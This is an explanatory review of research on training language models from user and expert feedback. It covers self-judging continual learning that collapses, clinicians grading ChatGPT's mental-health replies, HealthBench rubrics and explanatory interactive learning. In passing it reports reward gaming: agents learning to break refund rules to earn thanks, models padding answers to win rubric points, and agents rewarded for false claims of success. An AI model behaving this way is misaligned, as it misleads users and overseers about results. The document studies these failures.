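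Li and colleagues also found that simulated users give unrealistically good feedback. An AI annotator found feedback that was relevant, specific, supported by the answer and actionable in 97% of tasks with simulated users, but only 50% of those with real users. This is a reason for caution about the personalisation results above and the invented complaints in Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests.

SLIFT's weak point is that the model being corrected also sorts the corrections. If the model treats every year divisible by four as a leap year, it may label a user's correction that 2100 is not a leap year as Null, because the correction seems to conflict with a valid answer. A separate AI judge agreed with about 84% of the labels on real chats, but the judge could share some of the model's errors.

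One of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' tests suggests that a model may be worse at recognising corrections to errors it can't fix without feedback. They had Gemini 3 Flash choose between the small model's revisions written with and without feedback, in cases where only the revision written with feedback had fixed an inserted error. Gemini chose correctly 88% of the time when it could fix the error itself without feedback, but only 72% when it had needed the feedback.

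## A small model that trains every night on its users' reactions

Kleine Buening and colleagues mostly tested a single round of training. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026), a single-author preprint, studied continual learning over periods of up to a year. A small language model does tasks by day and trains each night on the attempts that a judge has accepted. The 127 runs differ mainly in who the judge is.

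The models are versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, small enough for a phone or laptop. Training on the device would keep users' conversations private, but nobody would check each night's update.

### One day in the shop

Most runs use a 1,000-product version of WebShop, a simulated online shop. The 0.6-billion-parameter model receives 30 requests a day, such as one for men's loafers in size 6.5 under $60. For each request, it searches and clicks until it buys something or has taken 15 steps. WebShop scores the purchase from 0 to 1 by how well it matches the request, and a simulated user reacts in words.

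The judge then decides whether the attempt becomes a lesson. In most conditions, a rejected attempt gets one retry with the user's comment as a hint, and a successful retry becomes a lesson too. At night, fine-tuning makes the actions in the lessons more likely, and DPO favours successful retries over the attempts they replaced. Training also replays the 150 most recent examples, which cover about 40 to 50 lessons. Each morning, an exam tests the model on 50 requests it never trains on, and the score is the average reward out of 100.

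As in SLIFT, training changes only an adapter, here one of a type called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). A language model keeps most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. If W is a matrix with m rows and n columns, LoRA leaves it fixed and adds the product of two narrow matrices:

W′ = W + AB

A has m rows and r columns, and B has r rows and n columns. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) traces the method to the hypothesis that fine-tuning needs only simple changes to W, which a small r can capture. Kongsilp set r to 8. For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000, A and B would then hold 16,000 numbers in total, compared with a million in W. A night's training in WebShop took one to four minutes.

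*LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024) found that training with LoRA made models forget less of what they already knew than training all the weights did, although forgetting still tended to grow as training went on.

### Five ways to choose the lessons

Kongsilp's first experiment compared four judges with a model that never learned, in five runs each. One of the self-judging runs crashed early.

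| Judge | How it accepts an attempt | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| True outcome | WebShop's own score is at least 0.5 | 63.2 |
| Stated verdict | The user says the purchase is perfect | 41.6 |
| The model itself | It reviews its steps and the purchase | 27.0 |
| The model itself, with the user's words | It also reads the user's reaction | 23.1 |
| None | No training | 14.2 |

No real service would have the first judge, because it would need to know the right answer to every request. The stated verdict is also idealized, because the program reads the simulated user's intended reaction without error. The stated verdict accepted no failures, but it yielded at most seven lessons in 14 days. Three of its five runs reached 54 to 61, and the other two stayed at 14 to 19.

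Scores in the self-judging runs rose quickly and then fell. By day 7 they averaged 55, or 45 when the model also read the user's words, compared with 62 for runs that used the true outcome. A week later, every self-judging run had fallen below its day-7 score. With only four runs left, the average of 27.0 was not reliably better than no learning.

Longer training did not help when the model judged itself using the user's words. Kongsilp continued five such runs for a year. Their average score peaked at about 52 on day 6, but by the end of the second week it fell to 15, no higher than before training. After a year it was 5. A run trained on the true outcome stayed between 55 and 64 after its second week. Three other adapter designs, two of which froze older lessons, did not stop the decline either.

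These scores mostly measure whether the model buys anything at all. Before training, it made a purchase in only 19% of exam tasks and usually ran out of steps. After 14 days of training on the true outcome, it bought something 99% of the time, but its purchases matched the requests no better than before. In the runs that collapsed, it had almost stopped buying. Making a purchase is a very basic skill, which may be partly why the model gained and lost it so quickly.

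Bad lessons are a plausible cause of the decay, since 17% to 47% of the lessons in self-judging runs were failed attempts. But the self-judging runs with more failed attempts did not clearly end lower. Self-judging runs also trained on retries, which the true-outcome runs did not have, and Kongsilp did not test the effects of bad lessons and retries separately.

Reinforcement learning can decay in a similar way when a model supplies its own reward. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), the model was rewarded for agreeing with its own majority answer, and its accuracy on test questions collapsed just as that reward rose sharply. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar late collapse with a language model as evaluator, which was prevented by supplying true answers for 1% of the prompts. Kongsilp also recommends mixing in verified outcomes, but did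 not try it.

### When a thank-you follows a failure

To keep the judge from degrading along with the shopping model, Kongsilp trained a second Qwen3 model to score users' reactions, then froze it. The judge receives the request, the user's next words and the type of action the user took, such as leaving or asking again, but not what the shopping model did. It scores approval as 100 or 80 and disapproval as 20 or 0. If it marks a reaction as unclear, the shopping model learns nothing from that attempt.

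An early version did fairly well with users who reacted plainly, averaging 39.7 on day 14. Kongsilp then built an improved version and made the users more realistic. Some complained, some moved on without comment, and many who got nothing gave up politely.

Three of the five runs collapsed after the first night, to scores between 0 and 3, and never recovered. The other two reached 55 and 57. Each collapsed run had learned that night from one to three failed tasks after which the user responded politely. In one, the model failed to buy loafers, and the user wrote "thank you so much for trying to help me" and left. The reader classified this as full approval, with 92% confidence.

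A few mistakes could do so much damage because the first night had at most six lessons. In these runs, each step of an attempt also counted as a separate training example, so an attempt that used all 15 steps weighed several times as much as a purchase made in three. In a variant of the experiment, Kongsilp counted every lesson once and made the model wait for five new lessons before training, but two of the five runs still collapsed. After a bad start, the error reinforced itself, because a model that buys nothing produces only failures, and users thank it for some of them. In the three collapsed runs, at least 96% of all lessons were failures.

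The first night also mattered in other runs. Across the three WebShop experiments with a reader, seven of 20 runs learned from a failure on night one. Six of those seven ended at 3 or below, while none of the other 13 collapsed.

### Asking two questions

Kongsilp's next reader first checks whether the reaction is a clear verdict on the result. Thanks for the effort, sarcasm, a reluctant "I guess that'll do" and silence don't count. If the verdict is clear, the reader then rates how good the result was. The attempt is used for training only if the reader is confident in both judgments.

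On the same recorded reactions, the reader counted 1.0% of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, down from 15.8%. But it also missed more real approval, recognising 59% of plain acceptances, such as "ok, thanks", compared with 70% for the one-question reader.

Suppose that 15% of attempts succeed and that every failure ends in a polite give-up. Out of 1,000 attempts, 150 are successes and 850 are failures. If the reader accepts 70% of successes and 15.8% of failures, the model learns from 105 successes and about 134 failures, so only 44% of its lessons are sound. At 59% and 1.0%, it learns from about 89 successes and 9 failures, and 91% are sound. The same calculation for a weaker and a stronger model gives:

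| Attempts that succeed | Sound lessons, one question | Sound lessons, two questions |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16% | 71% |
| 15% | 44% | 91% |
| 60% | 87% | 99% |

The reader is equally accurate in every row, but a weak model produces far more failures for it to misread. The same error rate is therefore most dangerous in the first days and after any setback.

The improvement from 15.8% to 1.0% probably overstates how well the new reader works. Kongsilp built it after seeing the collapses, and its labelling guide contained an example almost identical to the loafers message. The large model that supplied its training labels also mistook half of the sarcastic and politely unhappy reactions it had written itself for approval.

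### Sound lessons that faded

With the two-question reader, four of five runs scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored by runs trained on the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after learning from one give-up on the first night. When Kongsilp extended the runs, the other four fell to 36 to 44 by day 30 and 9 to 22 by day 60, no better than self-judging. Runs trained on the true outcome still averaged 61.8.

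The model received few lessons of any kind, about two a day compared with 20 or 21 when the true outcome was used. The reader had accepted only about one in eight of the model's good attempts. Only 2% to 10% of the lessons were failures, so an excess of bad lessons did not cause the decline.

Kongsilp leaves the cause open. Scarcity alone does not obviously explain it, because runs with even fewer lessons kept their gains in an earlier experiment, though that one lasted only 14 days. Repetition might also be involved, since at two lessons a day the nightly replay of 40 to 50 lessons would reach back about three weeks, and the model would train on the same few purchases night after night. At 20 lessons a day, the replay reaches back only about two days. As a next step, Kongsilp proposes limiting the true-outcome judge to two lessons a day, which would help to separate the effects of scarcity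 and repetition from those of the reader's remaining mistakes.

### Customers who could not see the result

WebShop's users always knew whether a purchase was right. To find out what happens when users don't know, Kongsilp moved both models to τ²-bench, a customer-service test in which the agent changes bookings and orders in a database. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customers, who could see the conversation but not the database.

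About 80% of the lessons the two-question reader now accepted came from conversations in which the agent had failed but the customer had thanked it anyway. One customer asked to cancel all their upcoming flights, and the agent did not complete the task. The customer replied in French that it was perfect, and the reader scored the reaction 100. That score matched the customer's reaction, but the customer was mistaken about the outcome. Williams and colleagues' simulated users also could not see when bookings had failed, and they rewarded false reports of success.

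Thanks were especially misleading for airline requests. Before training, the reader detected approval after 30% of failed airline tasks but only 6% of successful ones. This may be because the agent should sometimes refuse. A customer who gets a refund against the airline's rules is happier than one who is correctly turned down, so learning from thanks could teach an agent to break the rules.

After 30 days of learning from reactions, the larger model's success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%. Learning from the true outcome also lowered it, to 13%. About three-quarters of the lessons from true outcomes were about airlines, where the model succeeded most often. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, but its score on phone-support tasks, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. Each condition had only three runs, and there were no runs without learning for comparison, so the difference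 between 4% and 13% could be chance. The gap was much clearer on airline tasks alone, where the model scored 2% after learning from reactions and 35% after learning from true outcomes.

### How much weight the results can bear

Across 97 of the 14-day WebShop runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons tended to have lower final scores. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exactly reversed. It weakens to −0.61 without the true-outcome runs, which had no failed lessons and all ended near 63. Kongsilp acknowledges that the relationship is also partly circular, because a model that has collapsed can produce only failures. The first-night comparison is better evidence, since all the runs started from about the same level.

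Kongsilp simulated every user, although the readers learned partly from real chats. Most conditions had only three to five runs, and larger models may judge themselves better or be less affected by a few bad training examples. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) gives some reason for optimism because its models improved from implicit feedback over long deployments with real people, though on a task designed for the study. No one has tested how often real users thank an assistant that has failed them, or whether a model would collapse as a result.

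### Corrections kept in memory

A system can also store feedback in a memory instead of using it to update the model's weights. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well this works with Qwen3-8B on 11 sets of general, academic and legal tasks. A larger model played the users and could see the correct answers or grading criteria, so its feedback was better informed than most people's.

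Feedback helped the model do better when it repeated the same task, raising its score on one academic writing test from 5.4 to 6.7, but it helped little with new tasks. None of three specialised memory systems consistently beat a plain search through past conversations. On a scale from 0 to 1, even the best search scored only 0.003 to 0.037 higher than using no memory, depending on the subject. As feedback accumulated, scores fluctuated instead of rising steadily.

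Ai and colleagues also set memory beside a LoRA adapter, using conversations with responses that the simulated users had liked:

| Method | Academic tasks | Legal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0.715 | 0.464 |
| LoRA adapter | 0.719 | 0.483 |
| Keyword search of past messages | 0.688 | 0.502 |
| A-Mem (memory system) | 0.711 | 0.489 |
| Mem0 (memory system) | 0.673 | 0.436 |
| MemoryOS (memory system) | 0.707 | 0.446 |

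Neither approach was clearly better. The adapter was the only method to improve on the original model in both subjects, but the gains were small and came from one round of training. Memory made the academic answers slightly worse, perhaps because irrelevant notes influenced them.

Memory did much better when the feedback was reliable and the tasks were repeated. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) gave an agent 97 banking tasks four times each. After each attempt, the agent wrote a short rule for later use. It succeeded 1.6 times as often as the same agent without memory when it was told only whether it had succeeded, and 2.6 times as often when it was also given the correct steps after a failure. Without those steps, it could record only what to avoid after a failure, since it did not know what would have worked. A second model could also use the stored rules. The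 three researchers work for a company that sells such a memory system, and the feedback in the test was never wrong.

Bad lessons can spread through memory too. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how an agent follows a faulty rule, records what it did and later derives the same rule from that record. Deleting the rule leaves the record in place, so the agent can derive the rule again. On WebShop, agents that stored general rules succeeded in 37% to 45% of tasks, depending on the model, compared with 45% to 51% for agents that stored only what had happened. The best results, 46% to 54%, came from agents that stored the events, derived advice for each task and then discarded it. These results are indirect evidence that faulty rules return this way, because storing rules may lower success for other reasons.

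Some memory systems also make a version of the polite-failure mistake. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) audited proposals that an agent had made and the user had never acknowledged. Of those that reached long-term memory, 86% to 100% were stored as confirmed facts. *MindMemOS* (2026) describes a more selective design that uses users' corrections to edit stored memories, except those that apply only to the current task.

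*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) found that asking an agent to edit its notes worked better against a stored error than taking back the claim in conversation. Two messages about the notes cut failures on later tasks from about 36% to 30%, although roughly three-quarters of the saved claims remained. A single strong instruction not to save the claim worked about as well.

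## Clinicians correcting ChatGPT's answers on mental health

Some users are badly placed to judge the answers they get. Kongsilp's simulated customers could not see the database, so they thanked an agent that had failed them, and someone in a psychotic episode may thank a chatbot for confirming a delusion. OpenAI turned to clinicians for help with such mental health conversations, and their work contributed to an update of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, on 3 October 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the programme and its results.

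### What the clinicians did

The clinicians belong to OpenAI's Global Physician Network, a pool of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them (psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners) helped with the mental-health work over a few months. OpenAI does not say how it chose them or whether it paid them.

Some clinicians wrote ideal responses to prompts about mental health. Others rated the safety of different models' responses, analysed responses from a clinical point of view or advised OpenAI on its general approach.

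OpenAI also wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describing the kinds of sensitive conversation and the desired and undesired responses in each. Outside mental-health and safety experts reviewed its definitions and policies. In one of the company's examples, a frightened user believes that aircraft are targeting them and putting thoughts into their head. The improved response takes the fear seriously but says that no aircraft can do this. It then offers calming exercises and suggests talking to a professional or a trusted friend. A user in that state might have rated a response more highly if it had agreed about the aircraft.

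OpenAI used the taxonomies to train the model and measure its performance. It does not specify the training method, so the clinicians' ideal responses may have served as examples for fine-tuning, their ratings may have shaped a reward, or both. OpenAI also made changes that did not involve the model's weights, such as expanding access to crisis hotlines, sending some sensitive conversations to safer models and adding reminders to take breaks. It also made the Model Spec more explicit about respecting users' real-world relationships and not affirming ungrounded beliefs.

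### Three measurements of the same update

OpenAI estimates from live traffic that responses falling short of its desired behaviour became 65% to 80% less common. The company also had clinicians grade responses to difficult prompts and ran automatic tests graded by a language model.

| | Clinicians: fall in undesired responses, compared with GPT-4o | Automatic tests: acceptable responses, August GPT-5 → October GPT-5 | Live traffic: estimated fall in unsatisfactory responses since August |
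|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related symptoms | 39% (677 responses) | 27% → 92% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% (630 responses) | 77% → 91% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 42% (507 responses) | 50% → 97% | about 80% |

The clinicians' column compares the new model with GPT-4o, an older model known for its sycophancy, while the other two columns compare it with the GPT-5 of 15 August. OpenAI gives only the relative change in the clinicians' gradings, so a fall of 39% could mean that undesired responses went from 10 in 100 to about 6, or from 80 to about 49.

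The improvement is largest on the automatic tests, partly because OpenAI built them from cases that its existing models had handled badly. Suppose two models each fail on 10 of 100 prompts, with no prompt in common. On a test made up of the first model's failures, the first model would score 0% and the second 100%, although they are equally good overall. OpenAI says it made the tests hard on purpose and that the error rates do not represent average use.

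The automatic grader's scores showed the share of unacceptable responses on psychosis and mania falling from 73% to 8%, a relative fall of 89%. The clinicians found a much smaller fall, even though their baseline was an older model. The prompts and baselines may explain the difference, but so could the training, if it taught the model to satisfy the taxonomies more than to satisfy clinicians.

The traffic estimates are closest to what users experienced, but they depend on finding very rare conversations. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a million messages, a detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the rest would find 90 of the 100 genuine cases and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in ten flagged messages would be genuine. The company warns that its estimates may change materially as its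 methods improve. Its estimate for self-harm also includes the effect of other safeguards introduced at the time, so it doesn't show how much the new training achieved on its own.

OpenAI also tested the October model on subjects outside the programme. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, accuracy fell from 46% to 44% and the rate of false answers rose from 49% to 52%. The company does not say whether the mental-health training contributed to these changes.

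### When the experts disagree

The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Some of that agreement would be expected by chance, and how much depends on how often each clinician approved of a response. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. At 74% agreement, the middle of the range, kappa would be 0.48 if each clinician approved of half the responses, because chance agreement would be 50%. If each approved of 80%, chance agreement would be 68% and kappa only 0.19. OpenAI does not publish the approval rates, but it calls the reliability "fair".

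For roughly one response in four, a different clinician would have given the opposite verdict. OpenAI says it studies these disagreements to learn how to align the model with sound clinical judgement, but it does not explain how it resolves them. Once it has written a decision into its taxonomy, the model can score 92% compliance on an automatic test with responses that clinicians would still disagree about.

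*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) gives a more pessimistic picture. Three psychiatrists used a shared rubric to rate 360 language model responses on eight factors. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was between 0.09 and 0.30, while researchers usually want at least 0.40. This statistic is near 1 when differences in the ratings come from the responses and near 0 when they come from the raters or from chance. Agreement was lowest on suicide and self-harm, where a bad answer can do the most damage.

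The disagreement was also systematic, with average gaps between raters of up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale. The psychiatrists rated the same response differently because each had a coherent but different clinical philosophy. For instance, one clinician might want a chatbot to give a hotline number as soon as a user mentions wishing not to wake up, while another might want it to ask more first, in case the user stops talking once given the number. Averaging their scores would favour a response that neither of them would give. Recruiting more clinicians would show how many hold each view, but OpenAI would still have to choose which view ChatGPT should follow.

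Narrower questions can produce much better agreement. *VERA-MH* (2026), a mental health safety test for chatbots, reports a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77 between practising clinicians who rated the same simulated conversations. Its developers had cut the number of questions and arranged them as a flow to make ratings consistent. AI judges agreed with the clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other.

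In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), raters who were not clinical experts reached substantial agreement on responses to users with psychosis when they applied criteria that psychologists and psychiatrists had helped to write. High agreement does not prove that the criteria are right, because these raters could apply a mistaken criterion consistently without being able to tell that it was mistaken.

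### Turning a physician's judgement into points

Unlike a clinician's rating of a single response, a rubric can be reused with later versions of the model because it states what any response to the prompt should contain. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health in general, with more than 48,000 criteria for grading responses. The company developed it with 262 physicians and later worked with the same network of physicians on its internal mental health tests.

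Each criterion carries points, positive for something a response should do and negative for something it should avoid. A grading model reads the conversation and decides separately whether the response meets each criterion. The score is

points for all the criteria met ÷ total of the positive points

Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, documentation for an open-source version of the test, works through the example of a 45-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes who is about to start insulin but is scared of needles and worried about low blood sugar. The first response below is from the documentation, and the second is an invented, weaker one.

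| Criterion | Points | Documentation's response | Weaker response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why doctors prescribe insulin | +5 | Met | Met |
| Gives instructions for safe monitoring | +7 | Met | Met |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 | Met | Not met |
| Recommends consulting a clinician about doses | +4 | Met | Met |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | Not met | Met |
| Explains things in an overly technical way | −2 | Not met | Not met |
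| **Score** | | **22/22 = 1.00** | **8/22 = 0.36** |

The point values are also clinical judgements. Here a response loses 8 points for inventing a fact, but it could more than recover them by meeting two other criteria. Another physician might think that no amount of good advice compensates for an invented fact.

### How well the grader matches physicians

OpenAI's original grader was GPT-4.1. To check it, the company collected 60,896 judgements from physicians on whether responses met given criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored a macro F1 of 0.709 against these judgements. Macro F1 gives equal weight to recognising criteria that a response meets and those it doesn't. Physicians answered "met" 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro F1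 of only about 0.44. Physicians compared with one another scored between 0.57 and 0.73, depending on the subject, so GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as closely as they agreed with each other.

This is reassuring about the grader but limits how much a high score can mean. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and nearly all the cases had only two physicians, so there was usually no majority to follow. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how lenient individual physicians were explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, whereas the three psychiatrists had strong personal tendencies. One reason for the difference may be that HealthBench's physicians were judging whether a response met a stated criterion, after others had decided which criteria mattered.

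Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was unclear, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. Better-written test conversations might therefore reduce some of the disagreement, although missing or unclear information explained only about 3% of it.

Scores also depend on the grader. When Inspect Evals reran 250 of the conversations with the smaller GPT-4o-mini as grader, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.505 instead of the 0.60 OpenAI had reported. On the hardest conversations, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205 instead of 0.02. Both the grader and the sample had changed, so results from different set-ups are not comparable.

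### Current scores and the advantage of long answers

A longer response has more chances to meet a criterion, and 39% of HealthBench's criteria concern completeness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) therefore adjusts the scores for length. On HealthBench Professional, a newer test of tasks that clinicians do, every 500 characters beyond 2,000 cost 1.47 points. GPT-6 Astra's responses averaged 3,185 characters, which reduced its score from 68.2 to 64.7. These are the adjusted scores out of 100, after OpenAI corrected Astra's on 22 September 2026:

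| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 |
| HealthBench Hard (difficult conversations) | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 |
| HealthBench Consensus (criteria that physicians broadly agreed on) | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 |

OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is approaching a "noise ceiling" for the best models, where differences in score no longer indicate much about quality. It recommends HealthBench Professional for measuring further progress.

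On the original test, physicians writing without AI scored 0.13 out of 1, according to Inspect Evals. When they could improve on responses from the models of April 2025, they scored 0.48, while the models alone scored 0.49. Physicians working without AI may have scored lower partly because the rubric rewards thoroughness, so a doctor's short reply can be good advice and still miss most of the points.

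*Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports a later comparison that did not rely on points. Physicians wrote responses with unlimited time and internet access but no AI, and a separate panel compared them with models' responses. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant's responses higher than the physicians' on every criterion, including accuracy and communication. This is better evidence than the 0.13, although it still measures physicians' opinions of written replies and not patient outcomes.

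By June 2026, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 responses for OpenAI, which says it turns their feedback into rubrics and other criteria for measuring models. Rubric scores could also serve as rewards in reinforcement learning, but a model might then learn to raise its score by mentioning everything a physician could want, much as Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye.

### How independent the evidence is

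OpenAI chose the clinicians, wrote the taxonomies, trained the model and published the results. It calls the clinicians who graded the responses independent, but they worked as part of its programme, and it does not say whether they knew which model had written each response. OpenAI also has legal reasons to show improvement. It says a court has combined several mental-health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California.

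In OpenAI's favour, the clinicians' gradings, the automatic tests and the traffic estimates are consistent with one another, and the company chose to publish the clinicians' disagreement. HealthBench is also public, so outsiders can inspect its criteria and run it on any model, but they cannot do this with OpenAI's internal mental-health tests. Clinicians who advise a company also cannot stop a release. In April 2025, OpenAI overruled expert testers who sensed that something was wrong with GPT-4o.

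The small number of experts is a weaker objection. If their judgements carry over to new cases through training and rubrics, the 170 clinicians don't need to read a meaningful share of conversations, which they could never do when more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health. The problem is cases that nobody thought to include. The October update concentrated on three areas, and a user with an eating disorder might not fall into any of them.

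An outside test from 2026 covered that problem. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) compared OpenAI's models with Ash, an AI system for mental-health support, and reported these shares of harmful responses:

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm and suicide | 12.0% | 44.0% | 29.0% | 0.4% |
| Eating disorders | 18.0% | 58.0% | 54.0% | 8.4% |
| Substance abuse | 31.0% | 54.0% | 45.0% | 9.9% |

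GPT-5.1 did much worse than GPT-5, although OpenAI had by then added mental health and emotional reliance to its standard pre-release safety tests. The rates depend on the study's definition of harm and on one version of the prompt, and the comparison favours a specialised product over general assistants. Still, they give reason to doubt that passing OpenAI's tests guarantees safe answers in tests designed by others.

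Newer models did better in Transluce's simulations later in 2026, except where the signs of a crisis were less obvious. Both OpenAI and outside researchers have worked on such cases. In May 2026 OpenAI described updates that help ChatGPT detect risk that builds up over time. OpenAI also tested GPT-6 Astra in long simulated conversations with difficult users, grading every reply instead of just the last, and reports that it did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) also uses simulated users, including a depressed one who keeps playing down any mention of suicidal thoughts.

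### Asking the public about the rules

Expert knowledge cannot settle every dispute about how a chatbot should behave. Whether it should write a one-sided political essay, for example, is mostly a question of values. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to use the public's views to change the Model Spec, the company's written rules, rather than to train a model directly.

OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each received 5 to 20 prompts on contentious subjects, ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed with it most often over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

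The company tried two ways of turning these disagreements into new rules. In one, a model proposed changes to the Model Spec and kept those that brought the automatic rankings closer to people's. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. From one conversation, the researcher saw that people would want the chatbot to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a point the automatic method missed. But no researcher could read the responses of a much larger group so closely.

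OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and also considered risks that participants had not been asked to weigh, such as people using permissive rules for mass political manipulation. It adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest.

The 80% figure may overstate how well the written rules matched public opinion. The model that applied them had already learned from data on human preferences, so it may have filled gaps in the rules with what people tend to like. OpenAI acknowledges this influence. It also did not show participants the final proposals, so it could not confirm that the new wording matched what they meant.

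## Experts who correct the model's reasons as well as its answers

OpenAI's clinicians judged what ChatGPT wrote, not how it arrived at its answers. But a model can give the right answer for the wrong reason, and an expert who confirms that answer reinforces the faulty reasoning.

In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to recognise sugar beet leaves infected with a fungal disease. Each image showed a small disc of leaf on agar, a nutrient gel. The images were hyperspectral, meaning they recorded many more wavelengths than the red, green and blue of an ordinary photograph. The network was 99% accurate, which was suspicious because only about half of the infected discs had visible spots.

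The researchers then made heat maps of the image regions that most influenced the network. For infected leaves, the network relied on the gel, even when the leaf had obvious spots. The gel reflected light differently under infected leaves, so it was a good clue in this laboratory, but it would be useless in a field, where beet doesn't grow on gel. A plant scientist who saw only the predictions would have approved nearly all of them.

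### Correcting an explanation

To fix this, the team used explanatory interactive learning, a method that Teso and Kersting (2018) set out in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* It works as a loop:

1. The system picks an example that is likely to be informative, often one the model is unsure about.
2. It displays the model's prediction and the features that most influenced it, such as words in a document or parts of an image.
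3. The expert checks both and corrects them if necessary.
4. The system turns the correction into training material, retrains the model and picks another example.

If the prediction is wrong, the expert only has to supply the right answer. If it is right for the wrong reason, the expert marks the features that should not have influenced it.

One way to use these marks is to create counterexamples, which are copies of the example with the same label but with the marked features changed. For an infected leaf, the copies could all be labelled "infected" but show the leaf on gel of different colours. This makes the gel a less reliable clue, while the leaf remains a good one.

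Teso and Kersting tested this on pictures of clothing with a small patch added to one corner. In the training images, the shade of the patch indicated the type of clothing, but in the test images it was random. Without corrections, the model was 48% accurate on the test images. One counterexample per training image raised this to 82%, and three raised it to 85%. The corrections came from a program that always had the patch's location, so the experiment did not test whether a person would have noticed the patch.

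### A penalty for using the wrong features

Another way to use the expert's marks is to add a penalty to the loss function. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, proposed this loss:

L = Σₙ Σₖ −yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (Aₙ_d × ∂/∂xₙ_d Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The first term is the usual error. For each example n, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct class and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model gives class k. In the second term, Aₙ_d is 1 if the expert marks feature d as irrelevant to example n and 0 otherwise. The derivative, called the input gradient, measures how strongly a small change in that feature would affect the model's log probabilities. Squaring it makes the penalty positive whichever direction the change shifts the prediction. The third term is a standard penalty that keeps the model's weights θ small, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the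 second and third terms.

Suppose that a very simple model uses two features, x₁ for spots on the leaf and x₂ for changed gel. Each is +1 if present and −1 if absent. The model gives the probability of infection as p = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), where σ is the logistic function. The expert marks the gel as irrelevant. With two classes, the gradient for the gel works out as w₂(1 − 2p), so the penalty is λ₁ × [w₂(1 − 2p)]². The table compares two versions of this model, with λ₁ set to 0.1 and the third term left out:

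| Invented example | Relies mostly on gel (w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = 1.5) | Relies on spots (w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of infection for an infected leaf with spots and changed gel | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Usual error | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Penalty | 0.13 | 0 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Probability of infection for a healthy leaf on changed gel | 0.73 | 0.12 |

Both versions give the infected leaf the same probability, so the usual error doesn't favour either one. The penalty favours the version that relies on spots, which also gets the healthy leaf right.

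Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size. When they set it much too high, the usual error hardly counted and the model did no better than guessing. Choosing the value with the best accuracy on held-out data, as developers normally do, would be misleading here because held-out images from the same laboratory contain the same clue.

They tested the penalty on handwritten digits with misleading grey patches. When the patches became random, an ordinary model was only 55% accurate. With the penalty, accuracy was close to the 96% that the same kind of model achieved on digits without patches.

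The penalty can make a model ignore a feature, but sometimes the feature should count in the opposite direction. Ross and colleagues mention a model that learned to treat asthma as a sign of lower risk in pneumonia patients, because patients with asthma had received better care. Asthma puts these patients in greater danger, so a doctor would want the model to treat it as a sign of higher risk. Ross and colleagues leave this kind of correction to future work. Dix and colleagues suggest letting experts state how strongly each feature should count. For example, a doctor might give a high white blood cell count a weight of 0.8 and a fever a weight of 0.4.

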